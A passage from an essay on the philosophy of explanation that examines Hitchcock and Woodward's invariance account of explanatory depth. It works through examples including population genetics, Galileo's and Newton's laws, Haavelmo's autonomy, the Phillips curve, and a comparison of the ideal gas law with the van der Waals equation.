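Let p and q both be 0.5 and let s be 0.2. Out of 1,000 newborns, 250 are AA, 500 are Aa and 250 are aa, but the aa group contributes only as much as 200 individuals normally would. That leaves the equivalent of 950 parents with 1,900 copies of the gene. Of these, 500 + 400 = 900 are a, so the frequency of a falls from 0.5 to 0.474. The formula gives the same change, −0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.95, or about −0.026. Among the next newborns, 0.474², or 22.4 per cent, are aa. The Hardy-Weinberg law, which leaves out selection, gives 25 per cent again.

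We can now calculate what would have happened under stronger or weaker selection. With s = 0.5, the share of aa newborns would have fallen to 18.4 per cent, and if no aa individual had reproduced, to 11.1 per cent. With s = 0, the share would have stayed the same, as the Hardy-Weinberg law predicts. A medicine that removed the disadvantage of being aa would change a background condition of the Hardy-Weinberg law, but in the selection equation it would only set s to 0.

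Woodward notes that the equation also shows what does not matter. If selection continues long enough and nothing counteracts it, the allele a will disappear whatever its initial frequency and however small its disadvantage. Those two factors affect only how long this takes. The equation still has no variables for migration, mutation or unequal segregation, which remain background conditions. It is deeper than the Hardy-Weinberg law because it adds one variable, and geneticists can deepen it further by adding others.

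### Explaining one generalization by another

Newton's formula explains Galileo's law itself, as well as the fall of a particular stone. If the Earth had twice its mass, the law of falling bodies would be h = 9.8t², and on Mars it is about h = 1.9t². Interventions on the mass or the radius produce alternatives to Galileo's law, which shows what its truth depends on. Galileo's law follows from Newton's only approximately, because gravity is slightly weaker at the top of a fall than at the bottom. Over 100 metres, the difference is about 0.003%.

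Explanations of this kind were a notorious difficulty for Hempel's model. In a footnote to their 1948 paper, Hempel and Paul Oppenheim admitted that they could not distinguish genuine explanations of laws from spurious ones. One can deduce Galileo's law from Newton's laws, but also from the conjunction of Galileo's law and the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Both deductions are valid and have laws as premises.

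Hitchcock and Woodward can explain what is wrong with deducing Galileo's law from its conjunction with the gas law. The conjunction's variables are the height and time of a fall and the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Heating the gas or dropping the stone from higher up changes the values of these variables, but neither would replace Galileo's law with a different one. The conjunction therefore doesn't show what the truth of Galileo's law depends on. Nor does it show what the truth of the gas law depends on, since changing the height of the fall wouldn't change that law either.

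Deducing a narrower statement from a wider one is thus not enough to explain the narrower one. Woodward gives another example, from cosmology. Every region of space with a radius of one metre within ten light years of the Earth contains background radiation at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This follows from the corresponding statement about the whole universe, but neither statement is invariant under any intervention. Both depend on conditions in the very early universe, which an explanation would have to include.

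Some explanations of general facts do not fit this pattern. The stability of planetary orbits depends mathematically on the number of dimensions of space-time, but it makes little sense to speak of intervening on that number. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore suggest that a derivation of this kind answers a what-if question without giving a causal explanation. *Plumbing metaphysical explanatory depth* (Emmerson, 2022) extends their measure of depth to non-causal explanations, such as explaining that someone is a billionaire by citing their wealth.

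### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues think that insensitivity to background conditions is two separate virtues. A generalization has more *breadth* than another if it holds under all the same background conditions and some others as well. It has more *guidance* if it states a condition that the other depends on but leaves out. In the cholesterol example, they think "high LDL causes heart disease" is no broader than "high cholesterol causes heart disease" but gives more guidance because it identifies the harmful kind. They equate the seventh way with guidance and argue that Hitchcock and Woodward's account excludes breadth.

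In Blanchard and colleagues' best example of breadth, pregnancy sometimes causes a pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs, by causing thrombosis, the formation of a blood clot. Smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis, so "thrombosis causes embolisms" is broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms". Suppose Jane became pregnant, developed a clot and had an embolism. We can use an explanation citing her pregnancy to say what would have happened had she not been pregnant, and one citing the clot to say what would have happened without it. Neither set of what-if questions includes the other, so Hitchcock and Woodward have no reason to call either explanation deeper, but Blanchard and colleagues think the one citing the clot is better.

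The example exposes a gap in the argument that reduces the sixth way to the seventh. Smoking can affect whether someone has an embolism. The generalization about thrombosis does not mention smoking, but it holds for smokers and non-smokers alike, because in this example smoking causes embolisms only by causing clots. One can therefore make a generalization less sensitive to a background condition by citing a cause nearer to the outcome, through which the condition has its effect, without adding the condition itself as a variable.

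Hitchcock and Woodward could reply that thrombosis is itself a variable that the generalization about pregnancy leaves out. This is true, but citing thrombosis alone replaces one variable with another, and we can no longer say what would have happened if Jane had not been pregnant. To answer both that question and the one about thrombosis, we have to cite the whole chain from pregnancy to clot to embolism. Elsewhere in their paper they allow explanations to be "stacked" in this way. On their account, the chain should count as deeper than either of its links, and the links should remain unranked. That seems reasonable, though it doesn't credit the thrombosis explanation with the advantage that Blanchard and colleagues see in it.

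Another of their examples is easier to answer. Suppose that a gene makes people take risks, and that Mary, who has it, went bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where people can find and afford a place to jump, while "the gene causes risk-taking" holds wherever there are risks to take. But the broader generalization explains why Mary took a risk, not why she went bungee-jumping, and Hitchcock and Woodward compare only generalizations that are meant to explain the same outcome. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that the examples of Jane and Mary differ in this respect, but they treat both as cases of breadth because, in each, the broader generalization shows that the outcome was more or less bound to happen.

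Guidance also does not quite match the seventh way of deepening a generalization. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients who have variant A of a gene. Among patients with variant B, it cures some and makes others worse. "Among patients with variant A, the treatment causes recovery" gives doctors more guidance than "the treatment causes recovery", because they can use it to judge when the treatment is safe. But it implies nothing about patients with variant B, just as Galileo's law with "on Earth" added implies nothing about Mars. By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, the restriction makes the claim less open to exceptions but no deeper. Making it deeper would require treating the gene as a variable and specifying the treatment's effect for each variant. In the example nobody can specify the effect for variant B, because it depends on details too fine to describe.

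Which virtue matters more can depend on one's goal. Someone who wants to reduce embolisms in the whole population should look for broad generalizations, such as the one about thrombosis. Someone designing a test for pregnant women needs to know under what conditions pregnancy causes embolisms, which is a matter of guidance.

Blanchard and colleagues also use guidance to explain why scientists value knowledge of mechanisms. When one neuron signals to another, it releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the other side. Learning these steps reveals hardly any new circumstances in which the signal would arrive, so it adds little breadth. But it reveals that a drug could block the signal by occupying the receptors. This case fits Hitchcock and Woodward's account well, since a deeper generalization would include a variable for whether the receptors are free.

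The distinction disappears for laws without exceptions, because a law that holds in all circumstances has no further conditions to mention. This may be why the reduction looks so convincing in the case of Galileo and Newton. Newton's formula holds in many more places than Galileo's law, and we can also see from it which features of those places matter.

### Experiments on judgments of stability

So far, the evidence that insensitivity to the background improves an explanation has come from philosophers' reactions to their own examples. In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) tested whether other people share these reactions. They call a causal relationship stable if it holds across a range of background circumstances. Because an unstable relationship may also be weaker on average, they kept the average strength the same, measuring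 it by ΔP, the proportion of cases that show the effect when the cause is present minus the proportion when it is absent.

In the first experiment, 182 people recruited online played the part of scientists on a fictional planet. One story concerned zelmos, lizard-like animals that may get sore antennas from eating yona plants. Participants saw results for zelmos that drank salty water and zelmos that drank fresh water. In the stable version, ΔP was about 0.4 in both groups. In the unstable version, it was above 0.8 with salty water and about zero with fresh water, which again averages to about 0.4. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with claims that did not mention the water, such as that eating yonas causes sore antennas.

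Participants agreed much less with the claims about unstable relationships. The partial eta squared was 0.48, and anything above 0.14 is conventionally considered large. It made no difference whether a claim was about zelmos in general or a single animal, or whether it was worded as a causal claim or an explanation. Vasilyeva and colleagues had thought that stability might matter more for explanations, but found no sign of this.

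The unstable relationship in this experiment held for only half of the animals, so participants may have been objecting to the number of exceptions. In a second experiment, with 393 participants, Vasilyeva and colleagues set the share of animals living in the favourable condition, such as drinking salty water, at 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Participants again rated unstable relationships lower, and the share had no significant effect. They seem to have cared about the circumstances in which a relationship would hold, and not just about how many actual cases it covered. To keep the average strength constant, however, the researchers had to make the relationship stronger when the favourable condition was rarer, which could have hidden an effect of the share. They report a further study that rules this out.

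The third experiment used a more realistic story and asked people what they would do. Its 201 participants read about a fictional trial in which people who took folate, a B vitamin, ended up with twice the average bone density of people who took a placebo. In the stable version, folate worked equally well for people with either of two equally common gene variants. In the unstable version, it worked only for people with one of them. Participants did not know which variant they had. Those who read the unstable version agreed less that folate increases bone density and were less willing to consider taking it, by 0.42 standard deviations. The two groups were about equally interested in a free brochure and in joining a clinical trial. The researchers excluded another 119 people, more than a third of the total, for failing a memory check.

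Vasilyeva and colleagues argue that because the expected benefit of folate was the same in both versions, the unwillingness to take it must reflect the instability. But participants in the unstable version faced an even chance of a large improvement or none, while the others were sure of a moderate improvement. Many people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average, and this alone could explain the result. That preference less easily explains the lower agreement with the causal claims.

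In a blog post, *Invariance*, Woodward cites these experiments as evidence that people's causal judgments are sensitive to invariance under background changes. The experiments do not show whether people value breadth or guidance, because the unstable claims lacked both. The claim "Eating yonas causes sore antennas" held only for zelmos that drank salty water, and it did not mention the water. Vasilyeva and colleagues also asked separate groups to rate claims that named the kind of water. In the first experiment, these participants agreed more with the claim about salty-water zelmos when the relationship was unstable than when it was stable. But yonas also had a stronger effect on those zelmos in the unstable version, so guidance may not explain the higher ratings.

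### Accuracy against depth

A generalization with more variables is not always more accurate. Newton's formula, with the Earth's mass and average radius, gives g as 9.82 metres per second squared everywhere on the Earth's surface. The measured value at the equator is 9.78, because the Earth rotates and bulges there. For a fall of 100 metres at the equator, Galileo's law with the measured value gives 4.522 seconds, which is more accurate than the 4.513 seconds from Newton's formula. Adding the Earth's rotation and shape as variables can restore the accuracy here.

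Hitchcock and Woodward doubt that this is always possible. Even when one fills in the details of an ordinary garden, a physiological theory of plant growth may not exactly reproduce the plant equation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant receives 20 grams of fertilizer and different amounts of water:

| Water | Actual height | Plant equation | Physiological theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 litres | 35 cm | 35 cm | 33 cm |
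| 12 litres | 39 cm | 39 cm | 37 cm |
| 30 litres | 28 cm | 75 cm | 30 cm |

A gardener who never gives the plant much more than 12 litres would do better to use the plant equation. The theory's predicted heights are two centimetres out in every row, but it correctly implies that two more litres would add four centimetres and that 30 litres would stunt the plant. Changes like these matter most for what-if questions, so it is reasonable to call the theory deeper and the plant equation more accurate within its range.

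The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that physics is full of such cases. She distinguished phenomenological laws, such as the exponential decay laws for unstable isotopes, from fundamental laws, such as Schrödinger's equation. Physicists arrive at phenomenological laws mainly through experiment. According to Cartwright, deriving one from a fundamental law always takes more than filling in the details of the situation. Physicists also ignore all but a few of the factors at work, drop small terms and replace equations they cannot solve with equations they can. The result often describes the system less accurately than the experimental law.

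Hitchcock and Woodward agree with Cartwright that accuracy and explanatory depth can conflict, though they do not say whether she is right about physics. A deep explanation still needs some accuracy, because the canonical form requires the values of its variables to be at least approximately true of the system. If the physiological theory had given the plant a height of two metres, it could not have explained why the plant grew to 35 centimetres, however many variables it contained.

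## Deciding which range is wider

Newton's formula clearly has a wider range of invariance than Galileo's law, but harder cases require a rule for comparing ranges. One appealing rule is to ask which generalization applies to more things.

### The number of systems covered

A generalization has wide scope if it applies to many systems, or to many kinds of system. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that scope has little to do with depth, and ask us to imagine two nerve circuits. Circuit N1 occurs in animals as different as snails and humans, and the same generalizations describe it in all of them. Circuit N2 occurs in only one species of snail. The generalizations about N1 have much wider scope, but both sets of generalizations could hold under the same interventions on the neurons. A biologist could then learn just as much about what makes N2 fire as about what makes N1 fire.

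Woodward had distinguished scope from invariance in 2000. The scope of a generalization depends on how many systems it actually covers, while its invariance depends on whether it would still hold if a system changed. Suppose only one spring in the universe has a certain stiffness. Hooke's law for that stiffness has the narrowest possible scope, but it may hold over a wide range of extensions, and finding a million more such springs would not help explain why this one pulls as hard as it does. Even the statement about the coins in Clinton's pocket would be highly invariant if the pocket could turn every coin into a dime, although its scope would still be one pocket on one day.

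A generalization can also have wide scope without being invariant. Hitchcock and Woodward's example is the statement about the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, which holds in every region of the universe but is not invariant under any intervention.

Scope and depth often increase together, which can make scope look like a source of depth. Newton's formula, unlike Galileo's law, covers stones on Mars, and a stone on Mars falls as it would on an Earth with Mars's mass and radius. But in Woodward's example, a law that describes both plastic and copper springs has wider scope than a law for plastic springs alone without being more invariant, because there may be no well-defined way to change a plastic spring into a copper one.

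This last verdict depends on what we count as the system. If the system is a kitchen scale, someone can replace its plastic spring with a copper one, so an intervention can change the material. We can then use a law that covers both materials to answer an extra what-if question about the scale. So the line between scope and invariance is clear only once we have decided which system we are explaining and what changes it could undergo while remaining that system.

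### Kitcher and Lewis

Philip Kitcher's theory of explanation, from the 1980s, gives scope a much larger role. Kitcher held that science explains by unifying, which means showing how to derive descriptions of many phenomena using the same few patterns of argument. This leaves fewer facts that we simply have to accept. A natural extension is that an explanation is deeper the more it unifies. The generalizations about N1 would then explain better than those about N2 just because more animals have N1. The uniformity of the background radiation would also count as explanatory, since physicists can use it in so many derivations.

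Hitchcock and Woodward think Kitcher has a more basic problem, which comes from his treatment of Mr. Jones and the birth control pills. Kitcher compares whole collections of arguments. A collection that sometimes explains a man's failure to get pregnant by his taking pills is less unified than one that always explains it by his being male, so Kitcher concludes that the pills do not explain why Mr. Jones fails to get pregnant. He treats the flagpole similarly, arguing that the best collection does not explain the lengths of objects by the lengths of their shadows.

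This solution works only if an argument explains nothing whenever a more unified rival is available. But Galileo's law unifies less than Newton's laws, which unify less than Einstein's theories. By the same reasoning, neither Galileo's law nor Newton's laws would explain anything, and there would be no degrees of depth. Kitcher could instead allow less unified theories to explain less deeply. Galileo's law would then explain something, but the pills would also explain, though shallowly, why Mr. Jones failed to get pregnant. Kitcher therefore has to give up either the continuum of depth or the minimum that separates shallow explanations from non-explanations.

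He might try to keep both by requiring some fixed amount of unification, but it is hard to see where he could set it. The plant equation may fit only a single plant, while the generalization about the pills fits every man who takes them, so a requirement lax enough to admit the first would presumably admit the second. Hitchcock and Woodward's own minimum admits the plant equation and excludes the generalization about the pills.

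In David Lewis's theory, which does not rely on scope, to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and one can always give more. After explaining a plant's height by the water it received, we can explain why it received that much, or describe the growth processes that the water set off. Hitchcock and Woodward agree that this improves an explanation, but they think Lewis leaves out another kind of improvement. If we know only that the charge on a wire is a cause of the electric field nearby, we know that the field would have been different without that particular charge, but not that twice the charge would have produced twice the field. Lewis's 2000 theory of influence could supply this further information, since it considers a range of alterations to the cause. But Lewis had denied that the laws connecting causes with effects are part of the explanatory information.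 Hitchcock and Woodward suspect that he would have said the same about their generalizations, and think this would have been a mistake.

### One range inside another

In 2000, Woodward proposed two tests for deciding which of two generalizations has the wider range. Under the first, if G and G′ explain the same outcome, G′ has the wider range if it holds under every change that G holds under, and also under some changes that G does not. The test covers changes in background conditions as well as changes in the variables in the generalizations.

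Woodward traces the idea to Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the source of the gas pedal example. Haavelmo says the relation between the pedal and the car's top speed has little *autonomy*, a term he credits to the economist Ragnar Frisch. The relation holds only while many other relations in the car stay the same. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more autonomy, because they describe some parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the others. Woodward notes that, to a very good approximation, any change that disrupted these laws would also disrupt the pedal relation, but a headwind or a clean set of spark plugs disrupts only the pedal relation.

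Haavelmo's main concern was with economic relations that fit the data well but have little autonomy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amount of wheat farmers supply is q = p − 2 + r, where p is the price and r is the rainfall, and that the amount people buy is q = 12 − p. When the market is in balance, both equations hold, and it follows that

> q = 5 + r/2

An economist could discover this short formula from past harvests without knowing anything about supply or demand. But if people develop a taste for bread and demand rises to q = 16 − p, the amount sold becomes 7 + r/2. The short formula then fails, while the supply equation still holds. Haavelmo calls a relation like the short formula *confluent*, because it combines several others, and he says it never has more autonomy than each of the relations it comes from. We can't identify the original relations by mathematics alone. Finding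 autonomous relations, which Haavelmo calls an art, requires knowledge of the real economy.

He also distinguishes autonomy, which concerns the changes a relation would survive, from persistence, which depends on which changes actually occur. The pedal relation could persist for years in a car that never left a flat, dry test track, but this would not make it more autonomous.

To make autonomy more precise, Haavelmo considers the class Ω of all the structures that, for practical purposes, the economy might have, and the subclass ω of structures in which a given relation holds. He assumes some measure of the size of such classes and says that the relation is more autonomous the larger ω is relative to Ω. He requires only that no size be negative, that Ω have a positive size, and that a class be at least as large as any class it contains.

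A simplified version of the car shows how this works. Suppose that the road is either flat or hilly, the air is either calm or windy, and the fuel is either normal or poor. That makes eight possible situations. Four rules predict the car's speed from the pedal and, in some cases, from other variables:

| Variables besides the pedal | Situations in which the rule holds | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Flat road, calm air, normal fuel | 1 |
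| Slope | Any road, calm air, normal fuel | 2 |
| Wind | Flat road, any wind, normal fuel | 2 |
| Slope, wind and fuel | All | 8 |

The rule with all the variables has a wider range than any of the others, and the rule with only the pedal has the narrowest. The slope rule fails in wind and the wind rule fails on hills, so neither range contains the other and the subset test cannot rank them.

Woodward acknowledges that the test ranks only some pairs of generalizations, and that it never shows whether a range is large in absolute terms.

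Haavelmo's measure could rank the slope rule and the wind rule if we knew how much each situation should count. But he does not say how to assign sizes, and he suggests "importance" and "credibility" as alternative names for size. His condition is also slightly weaker than the subset test, since it allows a class to be the same size as one of its own parts. Woodward writes that any properly behaved measure will give the wider range a larger size, which is a stricter condition than Haavelmo's.

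In one correction to Haavelmo, Woodward argues that autonomy can separate relations that explain from those that do not only if the changes considered include interventions on the relation's own variables. Otherwise, the statement about the coins in Clinton's pocket would be highly autonomous.

### The importance of the changes

Woodward's second test is to ask which generalization survives the more important changes. He admits that this idea is easier to illustrate than to define. His first example is that physicists expect a fundamental law to stay the same if one moves the system somewhere else, rotates it, waits until later, or sets it moving at a constant velocity. If a law fails under one of these changes, they are unlikely to accept it as fundamental, whatever its other merits.

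Economists care about other kinds of change. Many microeconomic explanations assume that people have consistent preferences and act in their own material interest. Woodward points out that drugs or brain surgery can make people violate these assumptions, but economists rarely regard this as an interesting failure. They do expect their fundamental generalizations to still hold when prices, incentives, or people's knowledge or beliefs change.

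The Phillips curve shows why changes in belief matter to economists. It describes how, in many Western countries from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low, and vice versa. In some Keynesian models, the curve was invariant under at least some government policies, which would mean that a government could reduce unemployment by raising inflation. The economist Robert Lucas argued that it could not, because higher inflation reduces unemployment only if employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a change in relative prices that favours them. Rational people will not keep making this mistake for long, so unemployment will return to its earlier level.

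Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people have long expected inflation of 2 per cent, and that past unemployment fits the curve

> u = 6 − 0.5π

where u is unemployment and π is inflation, both in per cent. At 2 per cent inflation, unemployment is 5 per cent. The government raises inflation to 4 per cent and, as the curve predicts, unemployment falls to 4 per cent. Then people come to expect inflation of 4 per cent, and unemployment returns to 5. A formula that includes expected inflation, e, gets both results right:

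> u = 5 − 0.5(π − e)

The original curve is this formula with e fixed at 2. It holds only while expectations stay at that value, so the subset test already ranks the formula with e above it. To judge the curve on its own, we need to consider the importance of the changes that would break it. Woodward notes that the curve would also fail after a nuclear war, or after radical psychosurgery on the whole population of the United States, but no economist would object to it on those grounds. Economists object because a government that uses the curve will almost certainly change people's expectations.

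Narrow scope would not have been a good objection either. Woodward says that if the curve had been invariant under changes in inflation only in the United States between 1870 and 1970, one could still have used it to explain why unemployment fell after the government raised inflation in 1915.

Whether a generalization survives a given change is a fact about the system, but it is less obvious that the importance of the change is also a fact about the system. Woodward says that scientists base their expectations on very general discoveries about which relations in their field have proved invariant, and under which changes. These expectations can be wrong. Physicists assumed that the fundamental laws stay the same under mirror reflection until experiments published in 1957 showed that radioactive beta decay violates this symmetry.

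But empirical discoveries do not settle which failures matter. Economists can ignore the effects of brain surgery because few of the people they study have had it. A neurologist whose patient has just had brain surgery can't ignore them, and may not care whether a generalization about the patient's choices survives a change in the price of bread. The economist and the neurologist could agree on every fact about what the patient would do and still disagree about which of two generalizations is deeper. By treating rare changes as unimportant, economists also let persistence in Haavelmo's sense influence their judgments of invariance.

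Importance therefore seems to depend partly on the discipline, or on what someone wants to find out. Woodward apparently accepts this in his 2003 book, since *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* attributes to the book the view that the explanatory context determines what is important. This dependence is not necessarily a defect in a theory of explanation, but it means that when the subset test gives no answer, one cannot ask which generalization is deeper without saying for what purpose.

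### Infinitely many interventions

In *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, the abstract of a 2012 talk, Alexandre Marcellesi considers three things that a "wider range" of interventions might mean: a larger number of them, more important ones, or a greater variety. He argues that none of the three gives the right ranking.

His argument about number uses the example of the gear stick, which infinitely many hand movements can shift. He assumes that the space of possibilities is dense, meaning that for any possible intervention there are others arbitrarily similar to it. Every explanatory generalization then survives infinitely many interventions, so the number of interventions survived cannot make some explanations deeper than others.

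One could respond by counting the positions of the gear stick instead of the movements of the hand. This gives a finite number, but it ignores that the way one sets a variable can matter. Someone who moves the stick without pressing the clutch may grind the gears and fail to engage any of them. Counting values also would not help with a continuous variable like speed or height.

Marcellesi seems right that counting fails, but the subset test does not rely on counting. It requires only that one range lie inside the other, as the range of Newton's formula for momentum lies inside that of the relativistic formula. Infinite sets can also differ in size by measures other than counting, such as length. A two-metre plank is longer than a one-metre plank, although both contain the same number of points.

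Marcellesi argues against the criteria of importance and variety with two generalizations that explain why some water in a freezer is frozen rather than liquid. One cites a cause that is "proportional" to the effect, meaning roughly that it contains no more detail than the effect requires. The other holds under interventions that are at least as important and more varied, but Marcellesi thinks the proportional one explains the ice better. Blanchard and colleagues mention a similar case, in which one can explain why water is frozen either by citing its exact temperature, −17.3°C, and a rule that gives the state of water at every temperature, or by saying only that the temperature was below zero.

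The example counts against Hitchcock and Woodward only if proportionality is part of depth. They already allow that accuracy may be a separate virtue, and they could treat proportionality the same way. The more detailed rule in Blanchard and colleagues' version also may not tell us more about whether the water would be frozen, since both rules imply that it would still be frozen at −5°C and liquid at 5°C.

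### Numerical measures

If we could measure the size of a range, we could rank generalizations that the subset test leaves unranked. For a single numerical variable, the obvious measure is length. Plant equation A holds from 1 to 10.5 litres of water and plant equation B holds from 7 to 14, so their ranges only partly overlap, but A's range is wider by this measure.

However, the length of a range depends on how one describes the variable. Suppose the same numbers are speeds in metres per second, and A and B are formulas for how far a 2-kilogram ball will roll. Measured by speed, A still has the longer range. But one could equally well describe the ball by its kinetic energy, ½mv², which for this ball is v² joules. A then holds from 1 to about 110 joules and B from 49 to 196, so B has the longer range. Neither description is more correct. The subset test avoids this problem, because if one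 range of speeds contains another, the corresponding ranges of energy are nested in the same way.

Another method is to choose a probability distribution over interventions and calculate how likely each generalization is to hold. In the plant example, if an intervention sets the water to a random amount between 0 and 20 litres, with every amount equally likely, equation A holds with a probability of 47.5 per cent (9.5/20) and B with a probability of 35 per cent. If the random amount is instead between 5 and 15 litres, A holds with a probability of 55 per cent and B with 70 per cent. Changing the distribution therefore reverses the ranking, even with the same plant and equations.

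Philosophers of biology have constructed more elaborate measures from information theory, which quantifies in bits how much one learns from an outcome. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Where every setting of a cause has one definite outcome, we can calculate how many bits each setting's outcome carries. The relation counts as more invariant when these numbers have a smaller standard deviation.

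For example, two lamps each have a dial with six positions. Lamp 1 is dim at positions 1 and 2, medium at 3 and 4, and bright at 5 and 6. Lamp 2 is off at 1, dim at 2 and 3, medium at 4 and 5, and bright at 6. If an intervention is equally likely to set the dial to any position, each brightness of lamp 1 has a probability of one third and carries 1.58 bits, so the standard deviation of these values is zero. For lamp 2, "off" and "bright" each have a probability of one sixth and carry 2.58 bits, while "dim" and "medium" each carry 1.58 bits.

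Now suppose that interventions choose positions 1 and 6 with a probability of one quarter each, and the other four with one eighth each. All four brightnesses of lamp 2 then have a probability of one quarter and carry 2 bits, whereas the outcomes of lamp 1 are no longer equally likely:

| Distribution over dial positions | Standard deviation, lamp 1 | Standard deviation, lamp 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
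| Positions 1 and 6 twice as likely as the others | 0.25 bits | 0 bits |

Lamp 1 is more invariant under the first distribution, and lamp 2 is more invariant under the second. A more serious limitation of the measure as a guide to depth is that it describes how a lamp depends on its dial, without reference to any particular generalization about the lamp. Hitchcock and Woodward need to compare rules that explain the same outcome, but the measure would give two rival rules for the same lamp the same score, even if one were wrong about half the dial positions.

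The probability that a generalization holds avoids this limitation, but it still requires choosing a distribution over changes. Weighting each change by how often it actually occurs might be the least arbitrary choice, but the probability would then measure the generalization's persistence instead of its autonomy. The pedal relation, for example, would get a perfect score for a car that never left the test track.

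## The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation compared

The gas laws allow a ranking of two generalizations to be tested against measurements instead of invented numbers. Hitchcock and Woodward rank the van der Waals equation above the ideal gas law, but they spend only one sentence on the example. Woodward gives the argument in his 2000 paper, where he presents the two laws as a straightforward case of one range of invariance lying inside another.

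### The two equations

For one mole of gas, which is 44 grams in the case of carbon dioxide, the ideal gas law is

> P = RT/V

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the number of moles and T the temperature in kelvins. R is a constant, 0.0831 when the volume is in litres and the pressure in bars. Woodward imagines someone connecting a rigid container of gas to a heat source. If one mole in a 25-litre container warms from 300 K to 320 K, the law gives a rise in pressure from 1.00 to 1.06 bar. The law explains this rise because we can also use it to work out what the pressure would have been at another temperature or in a smaller container.

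The ideal gas law leaves out two things: molecules take up room, and they attract each other. The van der Waals equation allows for both:

> (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, or P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

The constant b depends on the diameter of the molecules and reduces the volume available to them. The constant a depends on the attraction between them, which lowers the pressure. Each gas has its own values. For carbon dioxide, a is 3.64 L² bar/mol² and b is 0.0427 L/mol.

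For one mole of carbon dioxide at 320 K in half a litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 53.2 bar. In the van der Waals equation, subtracting b from the volume raises this to 58.2 bar, and subtracting 14.6 bar for the attraction between molecules lowers it to 43.6 bar. In 25 litres, each correction is less than 0.01 bar.

### Carbon dioxide at 320 K

Span and Wagner (1996), in *A New Equation of State for Carbon Dioxide Covering the Fluid Region*, fitted a long empirical formula to the best available measurements and published tables calculated from it. They put the uncertainty in density at 0.05 per cent or less for pressures up to 300 bar and temperatures up to 523 K. The later measurements in *P-ρ-T Data for Carbon Dioxide from (310 to 450) K* agree with their formula to within 0.1 per cent even at higher pressures, so its values can stand in for measured ones. Interpolating in the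 tables gives these pressures at 320 K:

| Volume | Measured | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 L | 1.060 bar | 1.064 bar | 1.060 bar |
| 0.5 L | 43.0 bar | 53.2 bar | 43.6 bar |
| 0.1 L | 99.5 bar | 266 bar | 100 bar |
| 0.06 L | 153 bar | 443 bar | 527 bar |

The range of invariance we get from these numbers depends on how large an error we tolerate. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the ideal gas law holds from large volumes down to about 2.1 litres, where the pressure is about 12 bar, and the van der Waals equation holds down to about 0.095 litres. Someone who has explained the pressure in a 25-litre container can therefore use the van der Waals equation to say what the pressure would have been in a half-litre bottle, whereas the ideal gas law gives an answer that is 24 per cent too high.

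The van der Waals equation is also accurate over a wider range of temperatures. At a volume of half a litre, it is accurate to within 5 per cent from about 285 K to 1100 K, where Span and Wagner's tables end. The ideal gas law reaches that accuracy only above about 510 K, because attraction between molecules matters less when they move faster.

Where both laws hold, the van der Waals equation is usually more accurate as well. At 320 K and 25 litres, the ideal gas law gives a value about 0.4 per cent too high, and the van der Waals equation gives one about 0.04 per cent too high. The van der Waals equation therefore has both a larger range and greater accuracy, as Einstein's formula for momentum does compared with Newton's.

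Woodward says, roughly, that the van der Waals equation also covers circumstances in which attraction between molecules is important and the molecules are large compared with the volume of the gas. The table supports this only up to a point. The equation still works at 0.1 litres, where b is 43 per cent of the volume, but at 0.06 litres, where b is 71 per cent, it gives more than three times the real pressure.

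### Whether a and b are variables

So far, only the volume and temperature have changed, while a and b have kept their values for carbon dioxide. Woodward makes his comparison "for any given gas", so a and b don't need to be variables for it to hold. But the van der Waals equation also seems to show that the pressure depends on how large the molecules are and how strongly they attract each other. If that counts as making explicit a dependence that the ideal gas law leaves in the background, the equation is deeper in the way Hitchcock and Woodward consider most fundamental.

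Suppose that a and b vary only from one gas to another. For nitrogen, a is about 1.37 and b about 0.0387, and the equation gives a pressure of 52.2 bar for a mole in half a litre at 320 K. The equation has wider scope because it covers nitrogen as well as carbon dioxide, but we learn nothing more from this about what could have happened to a particular sample of carbon dioxide.

*a* can be a variable in the explanation only if it makes sense to change the attraction within one sample. Woodward requires an intervention to change the variable's value for the same individual. He suspects that we have no coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout or a kitten, and concludes that there are no interventions on a variable whose values are kinds of animal. One could object to *a* in the same way, because the attraction between carbon dioxide molecules comes from their structure, and molecules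 with a different structure would not be carbon dioxide.

Interventions need not be feasible, however, and weaker attraction between molecules is easier to make sense of than a raven becoming a trout. Physicists can change how strongly the atoms in some ultracold gases interact by adjusting a magnetic field, although the van der Waals equation does not describe those gases. If something halved the attraction in the half-litre sample, the van der Waals equation implies that the pressure would rise from 43.6 to 50.9 bar. The ideal gas law gives 53.2 bar in both cases. Accounting for such a change would be a real gain in depth, like the gain from including the Earth's mass in the law of falling bodies.

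Nobody can directly test that prediction on carbon dioxide. The best evidence for it is that other gases with weaker attraction behave more like ideal gases. Scope can therefore matter indirectly, because a formula's fit to many gases is a reason to believe what it implies about changes within one gas.

As with the spring in the kitchen scale, the answer changes if the system is the container, since someone can let out the carbon dioxide and pump in nitrogen. Woodward raises the further difficulty that a law might hold for both materials but not for the steps in between. Gases largely avoid this difficulty. One can replace carbon dioxide with nitrogen a little at a time, and chemists apply the van der Waals equation to mixtures by giving a and b intermediate values, so the composition of the gas is a variable like any other.

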